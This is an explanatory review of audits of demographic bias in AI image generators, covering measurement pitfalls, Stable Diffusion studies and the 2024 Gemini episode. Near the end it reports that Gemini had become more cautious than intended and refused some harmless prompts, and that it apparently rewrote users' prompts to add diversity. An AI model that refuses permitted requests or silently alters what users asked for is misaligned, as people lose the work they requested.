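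With the English prompt, 46.2% of the people drawn by Kolors, a generator from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, were women. With an equally gender-neutral Chinese prompt, only 0.3% were. An English-only audit would have listed Kolors as one of the two most balanced of the eight generators. Many of its users presumably write in Chinese, so that audit would have missed the output they get.

The share of women didn't drop in this way in images from the other three Chinese generators, so the Chinese language alone can't be the cause. Wei and colleagues suggest two explanations but couldn't tell which was right: Kolors may have learned from Chinese captions that pair neutral words for a person with pictures of men, or its developer may have balanced the output only for English prompts.

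Testing one attribute at a time can also fail to show that a group is underrepresented. Wei and colleagues multiplied the world shares of young people, women and Black people to get an expected share of 5.3% for young Black women. The eight generators averaged 1.3%, and four drew none.

In those four, Black people of any age or gender made up less than 1% of the output, so a simple count by race would have revealed the problem. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium better illustrates what counting one trait at a time misses. Its shares of young, female and Black faces predict about 23 young Black women in 1,000 pictures, but it drew six. The shortfalls in FLUX (19 instead of 25) and Qwen-Image (17 instead of 21) are small enough to be chance. Wan2.1 drew 64, which is above the expected world share but below the 93 predicted from its own shares.

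The emotion prompts changed which people appeared as well as their expressions. People aged 40 to 59 made up 7.5% of the neutral faces and 53.8% of the angry ones. For "disgusted", the share of white people rose from 49% to 81%, and the share of Asian people fell from 26% to 2%. This audit found both absence and stereotyping, since middle-aged people were scarce until the prompt asked for anger.

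### A high diversity score for fair-skinned people

A general diversity score measures how much a set of images varies overall, but not in which respects. *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 measures, including one such score, to 1,574 images from Gemini 2.5 Flash and three older or smaller generators. One of the five prompts asked for a magazine cover with "the most beautiful person in the world", and 97% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images for it showed fair-skinned people. Yet the diversity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were between 0.63 and 0.94 for every generator and every prompt, including this one.

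The measure is called the Vendi score. Jaiswal and colleagues had an AI model describe each picture in words, and compared the descriptions with one another. Before rescaling, the score is

exp(−(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + …))

The λs are the eigenvalues of a table of how similar each caption is to every other, divided by the number of captions. The result can be read as an effective number of different captions. For 100 captions, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 100 if they have nothing in common.

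A simplified example shows why skin tone hardly affects the score. Suppose two captions of ten words each have five words in common, including "fair" and "gown". Their similarity is 0.5, and they score 1.75 out of a possible 2. Changing "fair" to "dark" in one caption lowers the similarity to 0.4 and raises the score to 1.84. Changing "gown" to "suit" instead raises the score by the same amount. Images of a hundred fair-skinned women in different clothes, poses and places can therefore score very well.

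Jaiswal and colleagues suggest calculating the score from the images instead. That would catch details the captions omit, but a change of background would still improve the score, so an auditor who wants to know whether dark-skinned people appear has to count them.

Another problem with Jaiswal and colleagues' combined bias score is that it can improve when pictures hide people's gender. For "a doctor performing surgery in a hospital", Stable Diffusion 1.5 got 0.06, the best result in the study, largely because surgical masks and gowns hid the person's gender in 42% of the pictures. Men were recognisable in 24%, so their true share could be anywhere from 24% to 66%. Jaiswal and colleagues recommend asking for masks to reduce bias, which seems mistaken because a mask changes only what an auditor can count.

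The benchmark found that the beauty pictures left out some groups and that the pictures for "people celebrating a festival in India" relied on stereotypes. All of Gemini's festival pictures showed Holi or Diwali, the two most famous of India's hundreds of festivals.

### Why the figures differ

The shares of white people and men vary widely between audits:

| Audit | Who the prompts asked for | Labels from | White | Men |
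|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balestri | A person, with no setting | DeepFace | 96% | 6% (Gemini), 71% (GPT) |
| Tang and colleagues | Two people in an emergency | Three AI models | Skin tone only | 86% in danger, 69% of bystanders |
| Gupta and Brown | Someone in one of 20 jobs | DeepFace | 59% | 76% |
| Wei and colleagues | A front-facing portrait | FairFace | 49% | 58% |

Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash drew nearly equal numbers of people from four ethnic groups for "the most beautiful person in the world", while Balestri found that 96% of people were white when the wording was plainer. Jaiswal and colleagues made only 15 such pictures, but chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap. The words "in the world" may lead the model to vary the people it draws, or Google may have worked harder on prompts about beauty, which critics are likely to test.

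Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter, though auditors can overestimate their effect. Gupta and Brown found that the share of men in images of a job typically varied by 10 to 13 points between their five wordings. But they made only 20 images per wording, and if the true share of men is 77%, chance alone produces a spread of about nine points.

The same face could count as medium-skinned in one audit and white in another, because audits use different categories. Tang and colleagues most often found "medium" skin, which covers tones 4 to 6 on their ten-point scale. In Balestri's test, the people Gemini generated for the prompt "a person" averaged 5.1 on the ten-point Monk scale, yet DeepFace labelled nearly everyone white.

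How far a generator appears to be from fair representation also depends on the population it is compared with. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared three generators' images of people with particular jobs, surnames or home towns with the American census. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from the census, partly because it drew many Asian people, which Mucher and colleagues point out is closer to the world's population. It also produced the widest range of skin tones, so it could have ranked first instead of last against a different target.

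Imagen 4 Fast matched the census much more closely, but of the roughly 15,000 people it drew, the classifier labelled only 172 as Black. Wherever the census put the Black share above 5%, Imagen's share was lower. As with OpenAI's entropy scores, a moderate average can hide that one group is nearly absent.

All three generators were fast, cheap versions, which may not behave like the full ones. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared several accelerated generators with the originals on 32 job prompts. The distribution of perceived skin tones shifted by about 11 percentage points in a version called Turbo, but by less than two in one called Lightning, a change that could be due to chance.

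OpenAI's own figures differ from the outside ones for several of these reasons. Its classifiers labelled 67% of GPT-4o's individuals white, while DeepFace labelled 97% white for GPT Image 1.5. Balestri's counts imply an entropy for race of at most 0.08 on OpenAI's scale, far below the 0.36 OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. His average entropy for gender over four prompts is higher than OpenAI's, at about 0.57 compared with 0.27. OpenAI tested an earlier generator with different prompts and classifiers, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether its products became more or less varied.

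Audits also go out of date quickly as new generators are released. *IMPLICIT-Bench* evaluated two that came out after Balestri's test, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, and gave them average stereotyping scores of 3.5 and 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 matched its prompts 99.6% of the time, so following instructions well doesn't prevent stereotyped defaults.

### Classifier errors and the groups nobody counts

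Classifier errors distort the counts of small groups most. Suppose a generator draws 1,600 white people and nobody else, and the classifier mistakes 2% of them for Latinos. The audit will report 32 Latinos who aren't there, which is not far below the 42 that DeepFace found in Gemini's pictures. The same errors would lower the share of white people only from 100% to 98%. Conclusions about a large majority are fairly safe, but a reported share of 1% or 2% may be entirely due to classifier errors.

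The complete absence of Black people from Gemini's pictures is harder to explain as a labelling error, because DeepFace would have had to mislabel every Black person in them. DeepFace also labelled about 41% of the people in Gupta and Brown's pictures as something other than white, so it doesn't simply label everyone white.

Neither study tested how accurately its method judges race in generated faces. Gupta and Brown checked only gender, on 50 pictures. One author agreed with DeepFace on 48 of them, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 13%.

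Some categories are unreliable even when people do the labelling. Mucher and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their classifier and compared its labels with those of two team members on 300 pictures. Overall agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.786 between the two people and 0.715 between them and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, kappa was 0.463. Gemini often chose "Hispanic" where the people chose "white", but the people also disagreed with each other.

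Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to guess the race of 300 generated faces. Their guesses matched the race named in the prompt for 89% to 97% of the white, Black and Asian faces, but they confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces so often that the audit combined all three as "Others". Because the audit scored guesses against the prompt, some of the confusion may come from generators that draw these groups alike. Either way, the audit can't use the combined category to detect a generator that draws Latinos but no Indians.

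Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, but make-up can affect the result. Balestri corrected for coloured lighting and excluded eyes and lips, but noticed that the women in the images often wore blush or warm make-up on the skin he measured. This may partly explain why women's skin measured darker than men's, and why Gemini, which drew mostly women, seemed to have the darker output.

Many groups have no category of their own in audits of image generators. DeepFace and FairFace label every face a man or a woman, so an audit based on them gets the same result whether a generator often draws non-binary people or never does. Neither program has a category for Indigenous people. Mucher and colleagues put Native Americans and Pacific Islanders under "other", where a change in one group can cancel out a change in another. A classifier with no "other" category assigns Indigenous people to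 a different group, so the audit can't show when they are missing and overstates that group's share.

None of these audits counted disabled people. Jaiswal and colleagues say their prompts don't cover disability, age, body diversity or LGBTQ+ people. The choice of picture can also make counting impossible. Mucher and colleagues asked for ID-style photographs and Wei and colleagues for front-facing portraits, which wouldn't normally show a wheelchair or a prosthetic leg.

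The measurement therefore omits some of the groups that the generators may also omit, and readers can easily take a group's absence from a table to mean that it has no problem. Better classifiers would help with only some of these groups. Non-binary people don't share a particular look, and many disabilities are invisible, so software that claimed to detect either would have to rely on stereotypes. Wei and colleagues instead recommend carrying out audits with non-binary people. For disability, an auditor could request full-length pictures of everyday scenes and have people count visible aids such as canes and hearing aids. This would still miss most disabled people, but it could show whether a generator ever draws disabled people when the prompt doesn't mention them.

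## Stable Diffusion: people left out, people drawn alike, and the effect on viewers

In 2023, two researchers tried to avoid the problem of classifiers' missing categories by measuring which sets of Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures resembled each other, instead of labelling the people in them. Stability AI has since replaced that version, so the results are mostly of historical interest. Later researchers have asked what people from the groups left out think of such pictures, whether the people shown look too much alike, and how the pictures affect viewers.

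### Who was missing from "a person"

For *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) wrote 136 prompts and generated 50 pictures for each. The basic prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person". The others specified a gender, a continent, a country or a combination of these, such as a woman from Bangladesh.

They used CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and lower the more they differ. To compare two prompts, they averaged the score over all 2,500 pairs with one picture from each set.

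| Set compared with "a person" | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A person from the USA | 0.77 |
| A person from Europe | 0.71 |
| A man | 0.64 |
| A woman | 0.59 |
| A person of nonbinary gender | 0.41 |
| A person from Ethiopia | 0.34 |
| A person from Papua New Guinea | 0.31 |

Ghosh and Caliskan also looked through the pictures and saw light-skinned faces both for "a person" and for the countries whose images scored closest to it. They concluded that Stable Diffusion's default person was a light-skinned Western man, and that its output risked erasing non-binary and Indigenous people.

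Similarity scores are much less informative than counts. The scores for men and women differ by only 0.05, and what that gap means depends on how strongly CLIP's scores distinguish men from women. Suppose the "person" pictures were a mixture of the kinds of men and women in the other two sets. If two pictures of the same gender scored 0.2 higher on average than two pictures of different genders, a gap of 0.05 would mean that about 63% of the "person" pictures showed men. If they scored only 0.05 higher, every "person" picture would have to show a man.

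Ghosh and Caliskan didn't count men and women because they wanted to avoid misgendering anyone based on looks. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives a count for the same version of Stable Diffusion, though the prompt named a job. Researchers made 100 pictures of "a financial manager" and had 30 people sort them by race and gender. By majority vote, 85% showed White men, 11% White women, 3% non-White men and 1% non-White women.

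The evidence that non-binary people were missing is indirect. The score of 0.41 means that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" didn't look much like its pictures of a non-binary person. But the pictures of non-binary people may be caricatures, and nobody could tell by looking at 50 faces that none of them was non-binary. The score does support the weaker claim that Stable Diffusion drew non-binary people as visibly different from its default person.

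Judging by eye, Ghosh and Caliskan found no Indigenous Americans in the pictures of Americans, but they acknowledged that this was "less verifiable" than their finding for Oceania. In the 2020 census, about 3% of Americans identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or together with another race. A generator that matched this share would still leave them out of a set of 50 images more than a fifth of the time.

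The evidence for Oceania is stronger. Pictures of "a person from Oceania" scored as high as 0.77 against pictures of Australians, but no higher than 0.31 against pictures of Papua New Guineans. Papua New Guinea has more than a fifth of the region's population, so a representative set of 50 would include about ten people from there. Ghosh and Caliskan also state that Indigenous peoples are the majority in Oceania as a whole, which can't be right because Australia has more than half of the region's people and few Australians are Indigenous.

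### What users said about pictures of people like them

In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues used the same prompts to study how people reacted to the pictures. They recruited 133 people online and showed them 50 pictures of "a person". Each participant chose 20 and arranged them in a diamond of eight rows, from the picture closest to what they had expected at the top to the one furthest from it at the bottom.

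The researchers also worked out how typical each picture was by averaging its similarity to the other 49. Participants agreed more about which pictures didn't look like "a person" than about which did. Thirty-nine of them put the third most typical picture in the bottom place, compared with about three expected by chance. The picture that appeared most often in the top two rows was there only 19 times, compared with about eight by chance, and it ranked 40th of 50 for typicality.

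Ghosh and colleagues see this as a large gap between what users expect and what they get. But the ranking is weak evidence of erasure, since a picture could end up at the bottom either because of who was in it or because the face was distorted.

The interviews are more informative. Ghosh and colleagues spoke to 14 users of Stable Diffusion (eight women, three men and three non-binary people) and showed them pictures made from prompts matching their gender or nationality. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either of his two sets. An Indian man from a city saw mostly rural people. He thought this made sense, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had expected one or two pictures of someone like him.

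A woman from Bangladesh saw no women in the pictures of "a person from Bangladesh". She found the pictures of "a woman from Bangladesh" fairly accurate, although she called them stereotypical images of villagers. She said of her Indigenous community, "We're small but we're there," but nobody in that second set looked like her.

An auditor using the usual categories would not have objected to that second set, since the prompt asked for Bangladeshi women and the generator drew them. The 2026 audits would also have missed what she noticed.

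Her case also shows how hard it is to tell when a small group is being left out. The Bangladeshi census puts Indigenous people at about 1% of the population, so even a generator that matched the population exactly would show none of them in about 60% of sets of 50 images.

Interviews like these can show that some people feel left out by pictures that demean nobody, and can describe what is missing in terms that researchers hadn't thought to count, but they can't show how common the feeling is. All 14 participants spoke English and already used Stable Diffusion, and at most two came from any one country. Ghosh and colleagues don't claim that the participants speak for their cultures, and they acknowledge that having so many women in the sample led to more complaints about missing women, although women would have been missing from the images regardless of who viewed them.

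The interviews also lasted an hour at most, and the researchers asked participants whether they saw themselves in the pictures. That question may lead someone to notice an absence they would otherwise miss. Participants' disappointment and anger seem sincere, but nobody followed up to see whether the feelings lasted or affected their lives.

Some of the anger was about negative portrayal. Ghosh and Caliskan had found that Stable Diffusion sexualised Latin American women in particular. A program that detects sexual images gave the pictures of Venezuelan women an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.16 for British women. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. The Venezuelan interviewee found eight black squares in her set of 50 and was too angry to talk for the first few minutes of the task. The checker had hidden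 the worst pictures, but she found the black squares insulting too once she knew why they were there.

### Measuring how alike the faces are

The Venezuelan woman also remarked that the women in her set all had the same nose. A non-binary participant from the UK said that many of the people in the pictures of non-binary Britons looked exactly alike. Ghosh and colleagues checked these remarks by calculating how similar the pictures in each set were. The scores ran from 0.62 to 0.79 for the Venezuelan women and from 0.60 to 0.77 for the non-binary Britons, and they took these as confirmation.

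But the scores for plain "a person" were slightly higher, at 0.67 to 0.83. By this measure, the two sets that participants complained about were no more uniform than the default. The participants may have been wrong, but more likely the measure is too crude. A similarity score for a whole picture also depends on clothes, lighting and background, so the same nose in fifty pictures may hardly affect it.

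AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, measured faces more directly. *Scientific Reports* published their study in 2025. They used Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version from 2023, to make 1,000 pictures for each of six races. One program cut out the face, and a network trained to recognise people in photographs turned it into a list of numbers. For two faces with lists *a* and *b*, the similarity is

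similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so that only the pattern of the numbers affects the score. AlDahoul and colleagues averaged each face's similarity to all other faces of the same race.

White faces were the least alike. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, followed by groups such as Latinx people at 0.54. In a small sample the researchers inspected, every Middle Eastern man had a beard and brown skin, and all the Middle Eastern women seemed to be wearing traditional dress.

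The network may rate faces from some groups as more alike even in real photographs. AlDahoul and colleagues report no comparison with photographs, so their figures don't separate the generator's effect from the network's. Geradts (2026) separated the two in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, which examined whether generated faces could be used to test the face recognisers that police laboratories rely on. He generated faces for 4,991 fictional people from 18 ancestry groups, ran them through eight recognisers and compared the results with those for photographs of real people.

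The recognisers gave photographs of some groups higher similarity scores than others, and the groups ranked in much the same order for generated faces. Part of the difference that AlDahoul and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from their network. The rest seems to come from the generator, because when Geradts compared generated faces with photographs of the same group, the excess similarity was about twice as large for non-white groups as for white groups.

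A hypothetical example illustrates "twice as over-uniform". Suppose a recogniser gives real white faces an average similarity of 0.05 and generated ones 0.10, while real Black faces get 0.10 and generated ones 0.40. Generated white faces then score twice as high as real ones, and generated Black faces four times as high. Dividing by the score for real faces corrects for the recogniser's tendency to rate Black faces as more alike, and the resulting ratio is still twice as large for Black faces.

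This excess depends heavily on the generator. When Geradts repeated the test with a small version of FLUX.2, the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.1, so the generator treated white and non-white groups almost equally. But it did so by making everyone look alike. The average similarity between different people was 0.33, compared with 0.15 for the earlier generator, and 40% of the faces were near-duplicates of others. A developer who checks only the gap between groups could mistake the smaller gap for an improvement.

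### Between erasure and stereotyping

Stable Diffusion XL also left groups out in the ordinary sense. AlDahoul and colleagues made 10,000 pictures of "a person", of which 47% showed White people, 33% Black people, 5% Indian people and 3% other Asian people. Men made up 65%. (The paper's discussion describes the vast majority of faces as White men, which these figures rule out.)

They then made 10,000 pictures for each of 32 jobs. In the 70,000 pictures for seven of the jobs, including firefighter, journalist and TV presenter, the classifier didn't label a single face Asian. Classifier errors are an unlikely explanation, because Asian faces were the easiest for it to recognise in tests on photographs. When the prompt was for a sushi chef, 92% of the people were Asian.

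The journalists are a case of erasure and the sushi chefs are a case of stereotyping, but the bearded Middle Eastern men are harder to classify. They do appear in the pictures, and neither beards nor traditional clothes are demeaning. But Middle Eastern men who shave are missing, as are those who dress like most other people in the generator's pictures. Ghosh and colleagues describe erasure as a stereotype spreading until it leaves no room for anything else. Their account fits these men better than it fits the all-male doctors, because repeating one kind of Middle Eastern man is what removes the others.

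Sameness within a group still needs a separate fix. AlDahoul and colleagues built two modified versions of Stable Diffusion XL. The first, SDXL-Inc, has 12 variants, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and picks one at random for each picture. This brought the shares of men and women, and of most races, close to equal. But the variants were trained on pictures that Stable Diffusion XL itself had made, so SDXL-Inc had no new faces to learn from and could show Middle Eastern people more often without making them look more varied.

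The second, SDXL-Div, was trained on about 16,000 real photographs. The average similarity among Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41, and among Latinx faces from 0.54 to 0.39.

A standard result in statistics explains why one repair can't do the work of the other. If each list of numbers is scaled to the same length, 1 minus the average similarity measures how widely the faces are spread, and

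total spread = average spread within groups + spread between the groups' averages

Suppose a generator draws only one group, whose faces have an average similarity of 0.6. The spread, which is one minus the average similarity, is 0.4. The developer adds a second group, equally uniform, so that each makes up half of the pictures, and faces from different groups have an average similarity of 0.3. The average over all pairs falls to 0.45, and the total spread rises to 0.55. All of that increase comes from the difference between the groups, because the average similarity within each group is still 0.6. An overall diversity score would improve even if every member of the new group had the same face.

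SDXL-Div made the other change needed in a generator that is meant to leave nobody out. It increased the spread among Middle Eastern faces by about half, from 0.39 to 0.59.

### The narrowing of skin tones in Stable Diffusion XL

Faces can differ in many ways, so an overall score may hide sameness in one of them. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, looked only at skin tone. They generated 50 pictures for each of 93 stigmatised identities with three versions of Stable Diffusion. The identities come from psychology research and include ethnic minorities, wheelchair users, people with depression, divorced people and drug users.

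For each prompt, they calculated the average skin colour of the people in the pictures and how far those people's skin colours differed from it. They measured this difference on a scale based on how people see colour, where 0 means identical and 100 means opposite.

| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 93 stigmatised identities | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
| The seven ethnic identities among them | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 |
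| "A person", with no identity mentioned | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |

Variety fell sharply in Stable Diffusion XL, the newest and largest of the three models and the one users preferred in its developers' tests. The standard deviation of skin lightness was also 19% to 32% lower than in three collections of photographs of real faces. Wilson and colleagues note that these collections already underrepresent darker skin, so the real range is even wider.

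They also argue, on weaker evidence, that the generators make pictures of stigmatised people in particular more alike. From version 2.1 to XL, the average difference fell by 46% for the stigmatised identities and by 43% for "a person", so nearly all of the narrowing was common to both. Wilson and colleagues emphasise that in XL, 65% of the pictures of stigmatised people were closer to the average colour for their prompt than pictures of "a person" were on average. But a few unusual pictures can raise an average distance, so more than half of the pictures of "a person" were probably closer than that average too.

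According to their abstract, Stable Diffusion also made the skin tones of ethnic groups more uniform than those of other people. This matches the results for versions 1.5 and 2.1 when ethnic groups are compared with "a person", but in XL their skin tones varied slightly more.

Wilson and colleagues cite research in which people could barely tell two skin tones apart if they differed by less than 5 points, and suggest that viewers may not see much variety in most of XL's pictures. This is too pessimistic, because they measured each person's distance from an average, not the distance between two people. If half of the people in a set had one skin tone and half had another, 9 points away, everyone would be 4.5 points from the average, but viewers could still see the difference between the two halves.

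The study's most convincing evidence of stereotyping concerns Black Americans. Their average skin lightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in XL, while the average for all stigmatised identities fell only from 59.6 to 57.5. XL probably showed fewer lighter-skinned Black people. GPT-4o later had the opposite problem, since many of the people its auditors labelled Black had light or medium skin. Both generators include Black people but show only part of the range of their skin tones.

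Wilson and colleagues also report that versions 2.1 and XL gave multiracial people dark skin, defined as a lightness of 60 or less. They compare this with the historical "one-drop rule", which assigned people of mixed ancestry to the group with lower status. But images of "a person" with no identity mentioned had an average lightness of about 58 in both versions, so by the same threshold they were also dark-skinned on average.

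### Whether newer generators still draw groups alike

In November 2026, Mucher and colleagues applied the face measurement to three newer generators in their audit of jobs, surnames and home towns. They calculated a "homogeneity gap", the average similarity between faces in the same group minus their average similarity to faces in other groups. They calculated it for whole pictures with CLIP and for faces alone with a face recogniser.

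In all three generators, people the classifier labelled Black looked most alike. FLUX Schnell otherwise produced the most varied faces, but its gap for Black people's faces was 0.110. In Imagen 4 Fast and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the gaps for Asian people were larger for whole pictures than for faces, which suggests some of their similarity came from clothing and style.

The older finding that White faces vary most no longer holds for every model. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the gap was 0.107 for White faces and 0.065 for Asian faces. Mucher and colleagues had no Middle Eastern category, so their audit can't show whether Middle Eastern faces, the most uniform group in Stable Diffusion XL, are still the most uniform.

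The people Imagen 4 Fast drew least often were also the ones it drew most alike. Of roughly 15,000 people, only 40 had very dark skin (a lightness below 40). Their faces had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for people in the next band, from 40 to 55. Scarce training data could cause both problems, since a model trained on few faces of some kind has little variety to draw on. But 40 pictures is a small sample, and if many of them came from the same few prompts, that alone would make them more alike.

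Some of the likeness among Black faces in the newer generators may come from the recogniser, because Mucher and colleagues used one that Geradts tested and report no comparison with real photographs. On two collections of real faces, Geradts found that recognisers mistook one White person for another only 13% to 17% as often as they confused people on average.

The way Mucher and colleagues formed their groups could also exaggerate the sameness. AlDahoul and colleagues requested images of people of a named race, whereas Mucher and colleagues used a classifier to identify Black people after the images were generated. A classifier is most likely to select faces with typical features and put ambiguous ones in other groups, which makes each group look more uniform. The pattern probably persists in newer generators, but its size is uncertain.

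### How the pictures affect viewers

AlDahoul and colleagues came close to testing the premise that viewers come to see the groups shown as the norm. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans in advance. Participants were US residents whose first language was English. Each saw six pictures, answered questions about the person in each one, and then estimated a percentage.

| Estimate | Less varied pictures | Effect | More varied pictures | Effect |
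|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of American chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White | Six White people | No significant change | One person of each of six races | Lower |
| Share of American accountants, mathematicians or tailors who are men | Six men | Higher | Three men and three women | Lower |
| Share of Middle Eastern men who have beards | Six bearded men | Higher | Men with varying facial hair | Lower |
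| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with covered heads | Higher | Three covered, three not | Lower |

Each effect is measured against the answers of people who saw no pictures (135 per question). The estimates about jobs test the effect of leaving a group out, and those about Middle Eastern people test the effect of drawing a group's members alike. Some participants were told that an AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had, but this made no significant difference.

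In their text, AlDahoul and colleagues report the direction of each effect and whether it was statistically significant, but not its numerical size or how many people saw each set of pictures. The experiments show that six pictures can change an estimate, in most cases in either direction, but readers can't tell from the text whether the change was large enough to matter.

People can change their estimates without becoming more or less prejudiced. Suppose someone believes that 80% of American dietitians are White, as firmly as if they had met ten dietitians and eight were White. If they treat six pictures of White dietitians as an additional sample, their estimate rises to 14 out of 16, or about 88%. If the pictures instead show one White dietitian and five others, it falls to 9 out of 16, or about 56%. The varied set moves the estimate about three times as far as the all-White set, which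 may be why the all-White pictures had no significant effect in the experiment.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as less biased, which is fair if people's initial estimates are too high. But if 80% were right for dietitians, 56% would be further from the truth, and the varied pictures would have misled the viewer. Any attempt to judge pictures by the beliefs they produce has the same problem. A set of pictures can correct the impression that only one group does a job while giving a wrong idea of how many people from other groups do it.

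The experiments also made the pictures unusually influential. Participants saw six at once, had to state each person's race or gender, or describe a beard or head cover, and then immediately answered a question on the same subject. People who come across an AI-generated picture of a doctor in a brochure do none of this. But they may see hundreds of such pictures over several years, and AlDahoul and colleagues didn't test repeated exposure.

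*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) measured, rather than estimated, how people judged real job candidates. It first showed that image generators make people unusually good-looking even when the prompt doesn't mention looks. Human raters gave photographs of real people an average attractiveness of 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 7, and they rated the faces from all 23 generators higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. This fits the suspicion that tuning on human preferences narrows the range of faces, although the study couldn't separate tuning from other causes.

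Newer versions were not clearly better. Between versions 6 and 8, Midjourney's faces moved closer to photographs when software scored their attractiveness, but further away when people rated them.

In the hiring experiment, 570 American adults assessed applicants for a customer service job. Everyone began with the same four candidates. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see applicants with ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces, and compared how the three groups rated an identical set of real candidates. Those who had seen the AI faces rated the real candidates as less trustworthy and less suitable for the job, and recommended fewer of them for an interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

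This is better evidence of harm than a changed estimate, because it involves decisions about real people who never appeared in the generated pictures. But the researchers had chosen AI faces that raters found especially attractive, so ordinary output might have a weaker effect. The experiment also concerns beauty, not the absence of a group. The effect probably comes from contrast, since a plain face looks plainer after several attractive ones. Seeing several male doctors may not make a woman seem less like a doctor in the same way. Researchers could test this by showing people generated doctors who are all men and then asking them to assess real doctors of both sexes.

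## Gemini in 2024: diversity added where it was false

In July 2022, while DALL·E 2 was still open only to a limited group, OpenAI introduced a technique to make the model's images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. The technique applied whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as "firefighter" does.

In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. At most about 8% of users could have said so before, since 12 times that share can't exceed 100%. DALL·E 2's earlier output must have looked very narrow. But pictures can seem diverse without matching the world's population, and the result doesn't show how close the new mix of people came.

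The technique also depended on what the prompt left out. "A German soldier from 1943" doesn't specify a race or gender either, so a system that followed only this rule would vary the soldiers as well as the firefighters. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew German soldiers from 1943 as people of different races and genders.

### What Gemini users saw

Complaints spread about three weeks after Google began letting Gemini generate images of people. Robertson described several results in the Verge article *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. A colleague who asked for the 1943 soldier got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. A request for "a US senator from the 1800s" returned three women of colour and an Asian American man, although the first woman entered the Senate in 1922.

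Other users complained about prompts set in the present. A former Google employee posted results for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" that seemed to show only, or almost only, women of colour. Sweden and the United States both have women of colour, so these pictures aren't false in the way the pictures of soldiers are. As Robertson points out, the question for such prompts is how a few made-up portraits should represent a varied group.

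Leaving white women out of pictures of American women is erasure, just as leaving women out of pictures of doctors is. It is unknown how often Gemini did this. If 60% of American women are white, a generator that matched the population would still draw only women of colour in about one of every 40 sets of four images, and those surprising sets are the ones people post. When Robertson asked for an American woman, at least two of the women in the results looked white.

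Some posts went further and accused AI in general of "white erasure". Sourojit Ghosh, whose studies of Stable Diffusion had found that it defaulted to light-skinned Western men, told the Associated Press in a report carried by Quartz that his research had largely shown the opposite. He found it hard to reconcile Google's quick response with the many studies showing that image generators erase marginalised people. His evidence counts against the general claim, but it came from other generators, so it doesn't show what Gemini did that month.

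### What Google said went wrong

Google apologised on 21 February and stopped Gemini from drawing people the next day. On 23 February, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

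Raghavan named two faults. The tuning that made Gemini show a range of people did not account for prompts where it clearly shouldn't. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. The second fault could explain why some users couldn't get the pictures of white people they asked for.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reported more specifically that the chatbot rewrote users' prompts to add diversity. The two accounts are compatible, because Google could have tuned the chatbot to do the rewriting. The feature ran on Imagen 2, which in Google's later tests drew people of only one gender for half of the prompts. So Google had a real problem to correct, but it also applied the correction to prompts that didn't have the problem.

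Google's cofounder Sergey Brin blamed the pictures mostly on a lack of thorough testing, according to Fortune (2024), which also reported that the parent company's shares lost $90 billion in value. Brin's explanation is plausible, because a team that tested only prompts such as "a doctor" would have seen its variety scores improve as the fault got worse. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the offence and bias "completely unacceptable" in a staff memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024), and promised better evaluations and launch procedures.

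Gemini generated no images of people for about six months. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that they would return with the newer Imagen 3, first for paying users writing in English. Google said it had prepared for this by making technical improvements, improving its sets of test prompts and trying to provoke failures before release. The announcement included no figures for historical accuracy.

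### Prompts that leave the group open and prompts that fix it

Raghavan's examples suggest a distinction that OpenAI's 2022 rule lacked. A prompt can leave out a person's race and gender and still determine them:

| Prompt | What determines who appears | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | Nothing | Gender, race, age |
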